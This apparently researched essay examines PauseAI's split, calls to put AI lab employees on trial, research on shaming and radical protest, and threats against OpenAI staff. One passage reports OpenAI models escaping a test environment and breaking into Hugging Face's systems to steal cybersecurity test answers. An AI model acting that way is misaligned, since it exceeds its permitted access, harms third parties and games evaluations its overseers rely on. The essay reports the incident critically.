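Yudkowsky has publicly supported the split, but his comments in the LessWrong discussion don't show that he supports PauseAI's ban on judging character. He denied that the split was "petty infighting" and said PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut ties with PauseAI US. When Ngo asked whether he endorsed the ban too, Yudkowsky answered that he was not endorsing the email paragraph by paragraph. He said that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic" to separate and would probably change his own group's name to do it.

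### Would trials leave lab employees a way out?

Elmore's talk of trials divided people who agree that the labs are endangering everyone. In *Holly's basilisk*, she suggested that "the Berkeley trials" might follow an AI disaster small enough to survive. She thought the companies had been creating evidence against themselves for years by describing the danger while building the technology, and by weakening their safety commitments.

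One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that safety researchers inside labs would have little reason to help PauseAI if activists planned to put them on trial after winning. These researchers can publish evidence that AI is dangerous, which PauseAI can take to politicians. The commenter also described the call for trials as an indirect call for violence by the state.

Habryka strongly disagreed. He said he supported such trials and that courts exist so people don't have to settle these matters by force. He pointed out that someone who threatens to sue him for libel isn't threatening him with violence. Asking for a trial means letting a court decide whether any punishment is due, and he said he would accept the result even if the court found that the labs had made the world safer.

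Habryka's opponents thought Nuremberg was a terrible model. The US Constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after the act, and the Nuremberg tribunal is famous for doing something very close to that. One opponent brought up Julius Streicher, a Nazi publisher whom the tribunal hanged for crimes against humanity, although his antisemitic propaganda had been legal in Germany. Readers might reasonably wonder what Elmore's trials would do to people who only argued for building AI. Habryka replied that the tribunal was restrained for its time, since the British had proposed executing Nazi leaders without trial, and that no court for such crimes had existed before.

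He conceded much of the legal argument, though. He agreed that the lack of a statute against building superintelligence should greatly limit anyone's liability. Prosecutors could instead use existing offenses such as reckless endangerment, which doesn't require that anyone get hurt. If he were starting over, he would call for prosecutions under existing statutes and new laws against developing dangerous AI, and he would say that "current AI lab leaders" deserve punishment. That position is much more defensible than Elmore's, but it barely addresses whether an ordinary engineer or safety researcher should face trial.

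Another commenter accepted that a trial isn't violence but still thought the threat was bad strategy. Sun Tzu and the economist Thomas Schelling both warned against leaving an opponent no choice but to fight. The commenter argued that threats of punishment make sense if a law or prior commitment already exists, but no international law forbids building advanced AI. They tentatively suggested forgiving almost everything the labs had done up to that point and strictly enforcing new laws once governments pass them, which is close to Shapira's view. Habryka thought a fair trial was a reasonable way out.

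It probably doesn't look like one to the person who would be the defendant. The threat of prosecution also falls hardest on the wrong people, the employees who speak openly about the danger. Recklessness in criminal law generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so an employee who says publicly that their work might kill everyone is giving evidence to a future prosecutor, and is less safe than a colleague who never mentions the danger. A lawyer would therefore tell employees to keep quiet, when activists want them to speak up.

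Elmore could fix part of this by being clear about who would escape punishment. A reader of her blog post suggested that if the labs stop soon, they can go free and even be celebrated as heroes, except for anyone complicit in specific war crimes. If they race on until people die, the reader promised to be in the streets demanding a tribunal. This threat gives people a reason to stop now. Elmore's own remarks about leniency are vaguer, so an employee who quits tomorrow can't tell whether quitting would be enough.

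### Criticizing the company or its staff as a group

Activists have put a lot of pressure on the labs without judging any rank-and-file employee. In September 2025 Stop AI's Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop, treating ordinary staff as sharing responsibility without singling anyone out. The group was less careful in its protest against Neil Buddy Shah, which did single him out.

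Others have appealed to employees' judgment. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin told Anthropic's staff to "stop deferring to Dario on politics" and to ask whether the company's actions fit the purpose they think it has. He accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and of mostly failing to support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He named two of the company's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, when he criticized its dealings with governments. An employee can look into those charges and raise them at work without first having to defend their own character.

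Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked for something more drastic in October 2026. His appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, makes the same basic demand as Elmore, that safety-minded staff quit. But Bengio assumes in the title that the reader cares about safety, whereas calling someone a "sellout" denies it. Bengio also isn't publicly allied with PauseAI. Fournes has written that people like him deliberately keep some distance from the group to protect a position in the middle. So people outside the movement's fringe can also ask employees to resign, and can do it without insulting them.

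Courtesy doesn't make the advice right. Scott Alexander, a well-known rationalist writer, argues in *Against SURA* (2026) against the view that companies must stop unilaterally and that safety-minded employees must quit whatever their role. He wants a global pause too, but he also wants a backup plan in case governments never agree to one. In that plan, the more careful companies get ahead of their rivals and then use that lead, perhaps two months or six, to do safety research with AI models just short of superintelligence. The plan is dangerous even by his own description, and it needs good safety teams at those companies, which won't exist if everyone who cares about safety has left. Someone who expects a pause soon has less reason to worry about losing those teams.

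## What does the evidence show about the effects of pressure on individuals?

No published study appears to have tested what happens when activists shame AI employees by name, either by comparing those employees with similar ones who were left alone or by counting resignations before and after a campaign. There is little research on AI protest of any kind. *Go Mobilize*, an early attempt to judge whether protests could help pause AI, based its lessons on the campaign against genetically modified crops. Arguments about callouts have to rely on experiments about other movements, a study of jail inmates, and what a few lab employees have said about themselves.

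### Public opinion

Researchers know most about how the public reacts to aggressive protest. For *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments with 3,399 participants in all, by Psyciencia's count. Participants supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways, vandalized property or did other things that seemed harmful or very disruptive. This held for movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion, and people's prior views made little difference. In five of the six experiments, support for the movement's central cause also fell. The researchers think observers judged the protests immoral, felt less connected to the activists, and so stopped identifying with them.

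An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. Calling a researcher evil would arguably qualify as inflammatory rhetoric. But publicly criticizing a researcher hurts one person's reputation without delaying commuters, so the public may react differently.

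An unpopular group can still help its more moderate allies. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members. Support might rise because the moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or fall because people blame them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement was aggressive. In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about one animal rights group and then read the same description of a second, moderate one. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches. Others read that it blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks with blood and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the second group, on a seven-point scale,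 was 5.25 when the first group was aggressive and 5.01 when it was peaceful.

The second experiment, on 1,656 people, used two invented climate groups, one moderate and one radical. This time the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 among people who read about these attacks and 69 among those who read about peaceful protest. Those who read about the attacks were also slightly more willing to sign the moderates' petition or go to their events. The benefit came from the radicals' tactics, since a radical agenda made little difference. The radicals lost support in both experiments.

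In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real campaign. The British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for a more moderate group, Friends of the Earth, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among those people than among others.

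News coverage of a United Nations climate summit that overlapped with the blockade could explain some of the change. The researchers reply that the summit doesn't explain why support for Friends of the Earth rose with awareness of Just Stop Oil in particular. This makes the summit a less likely explanation, but people who followed it closely probably also saw more news about the blockade, and the study had no comparison group that wasn't exposed to the protests.

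A much larger experiment found that extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports results from 8,001 French citizens who learned about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the protesting group and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

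The results of other experiments fall in between. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) found that radicals raised support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering (485 people). In an American dispute over fracking (455 people), the radicals only lowered support for themselves. Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, and found that extreme tactics made people dislike the activists but did not reduce support for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Joly likewise found that people disliked obstructive protest but did not significantly change their minds about its goals.

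Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the studies looked at different groups. Feinberg and colleagues asked people about the movement whose members had behaved badly, while Simpson and colleagues were mainly interested in a second group that had behaved well. The same protest can hurt the first group and help the second. The studies do conflict over whether aggressive tactics damage the cause and whether moderates gain. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to notice. The British survey also asked about both groups together. Outside a survey, people may hear about the two groups months apart and remember only that some activists did something awful. That could explain part of the difference, but the French sample was probably large enough to detect an effect as small as the American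 one, so the benefit to moderates is far from certain.

Even if the benefit is real, PauseAI may not have received it. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or even turn into harm, when people believe that the moderates and the radicals are one group. Some people confused PauseAI with PauseAI US before the split, but PauseAI's public break with the American leadership should make people more likely to contrast the two. If so, Elmore's callouts could help PauseAI most when PauseAI openly disapproves of them.

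All these studies measure the opinions of people with no personal connection to the target. Callouts of little-known researchers probably reach few such people. Readers who see these callouts on X or LessWrong often know the target's work, and some know the target personally.

### The person being shamed

Elmore expects harsh words to make a good person look inward. Psychologists distinguish guilt, feeling bad about something you did, from shame, feeling bad about who you are. This distinction roughly matches the difference between criticizing someone's actions and criticizing their character.

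In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt and shame. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and checked arrest records for 446. Guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend. Shame-prone inmates were more likely to return to crime if they blamed other people and less likely to if they didn't, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*.

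This gives weak support to activists who say that a researcher's work is wrong without calling the researcher evil. The support is weak because the study measured the inmates' temperament and did not involve shaming them. Critics also can't choose which feeling their criticism will produce, and some people will hear "your work is evil" as a judgment of themselves however carefully it is phrased.

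Lab employees also differ from inmates in how they assign blame. Inmates who blame others for their crimes are usually making excuses. An employee who says a callout is unfair may be making an excuse or may be right, and the study can't be used to distinguish the two. Counting shame as a success is also a problem, because the questions about wanting to hide accounted for most of the pattern that Tangney and colleagues found. Hiding might keep a former inmate out of trouble, but activists want lab employees to talk.

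Psychologists also disagree about whether shame is generally harmful. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, a critique of the questionnaire behind much of this research, cites Tangney and Stuewig's own claim that only psychopaths have no capacity for shame. If shame is part of having a conscience, Elmore could be right that it sometimes does good, though the evidence doesn't show how often it would do so in the people she targets.

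### What lab employees say moved them

In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers signed a statement asking Washington to help build the means to slow AI down. The statement is weak evidence that public pressure works, because the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so many employees could sign without defying their bosses. According to Nolan, the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but wanted to have the option later.

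A recent accident probably influenced the signers. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signers felt a general unease with several causes, including misalignment (AI models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and the prospect of models designing their own successors. None of the people Nolan quotes mentions callouts, but they were outsiders describing other people's motives, so this is only weak evidence that callouts played no role.

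Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. Explaining his motives, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

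Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, whom Elmore had criticized for staying at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said, speaking for himself, that more senior employees were more worried. He thought AI companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

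These are the kinds of admissions activists have been asking for. Hubinger and Marks made them in response to a colleague's resignation, and nothing Nolan quotes from them or from Coxon refers to callouts. Callouts may have influenced them in ways they didn't mention, but there is no evidence of it. Researchers had also been resigning with public warnings for several years before November 2025, when Elmore says her "call-out phase" began, so one more resignation is very weak evidence that callouts work. The episode fits better with the idea that lab employees listen to other lab employees.

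The accidents and worry inside the labs together had a more visible effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. The effect was still limited, since OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### Donations, recruits and lost conversations

Elmore says callouts bring in donations and recruits for PauseAI US, but no published figures appear to support this. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she gave a projected annual budget of $440,000, in line with the year before, and a goal of raising $1 million for 2026. These figures don't show how much money came in or why people gave it. PauseAI US could test the claim by publishing its monthly donations and sign-ups and asking new supporters why they donated or joined.

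She could still be right. A few hundred angry, committed supporters might be worth more to a group with three staff members than mild approval from millions. The Just Stop Oil survey gives a faint hint of how this could happen. As people became more aware of the blockades, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more, while others tended to support them less. But the trend was weak, and the survey didn't measure donations.

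Activists' impressions aren't a reliable guide. The earlier version of the Feinberg paper also found that activists believed extreme tactics would win popular support, but its experiments showed the opposite. Elmore would hear from people who joined because of a callout much more often than from people who decided to stay away. The $30,000 donor who objected to her 2025 announcement is an exception.

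Activists also report losing contact with the people they criticize. One PauseAI volunteer, who gave up a career in machine learning to campaign, wrote that he struggled to get "engaged two-way conversation" with lab staff, which he called a trade-off. He was not an especially harsh critic. He said he couldn't bring himself to treat AI companies as faceless villains, and that a recent campaign against Google DeepMind had taken its employees' feelings into account. So some of the loss may come simply from joining a protest group. Insults probably make it worse, as Boaz Barak's reaction to the Nazi comparisons suggests.

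The volunteer did think some shared anger was good for activists' emotional health and for their chances of reaching the public. Someone who has given up on persuading lab employees may happily stop talking to them in exchange for a more motivated group of campaigners. PauseAI would lose more by this because it hopes to recruit from the labs.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Stop AI and PauseAI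 both condemned violence at the time. Stop AI says it removed Kirchner in 2025.

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and wished Altman and his family safety and peace.

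The two suspects had very different links to the movement. Kirchner helped found and lead an activist group. Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though its moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. It says he held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events. Elmore told Goldman that the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organize. Moreno-Gama had also joined Stop AI's online forum but stopped posting there after the group's warning about talk of violence.

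Whether activists' rhetoric led to either incident is a separate question. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious followers. She says Elmore never advocates violence but does raise the stakes. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign for a pause. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment. PauseAI similarly argues that frightened people are more dangerous acting alone than belonging to a peaceful group that urges restraint.

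Neither side has shown what caused the two incidents. Weiss-Blatt's argument is also about predictions of doom, which PauseAI makes too, so even if she is right, her argument isn't specific to callouts. No evidence links a callout of a rank-and-file employee to either suspect.

Callouts carry a risk that predictions of doom don't, because they give a frightened reader a particular person to blame. Altman was already famous and can afford guards, but most safety researchers and engineers are neither well known nor protected. The alleged threat in November was against people at OpenAI's offices, where ordinary employees work. PauseAI says it can't predict or control everyone who joins its server, and an activist who calls a named employee a murderer on X has even less control over who reads the post.
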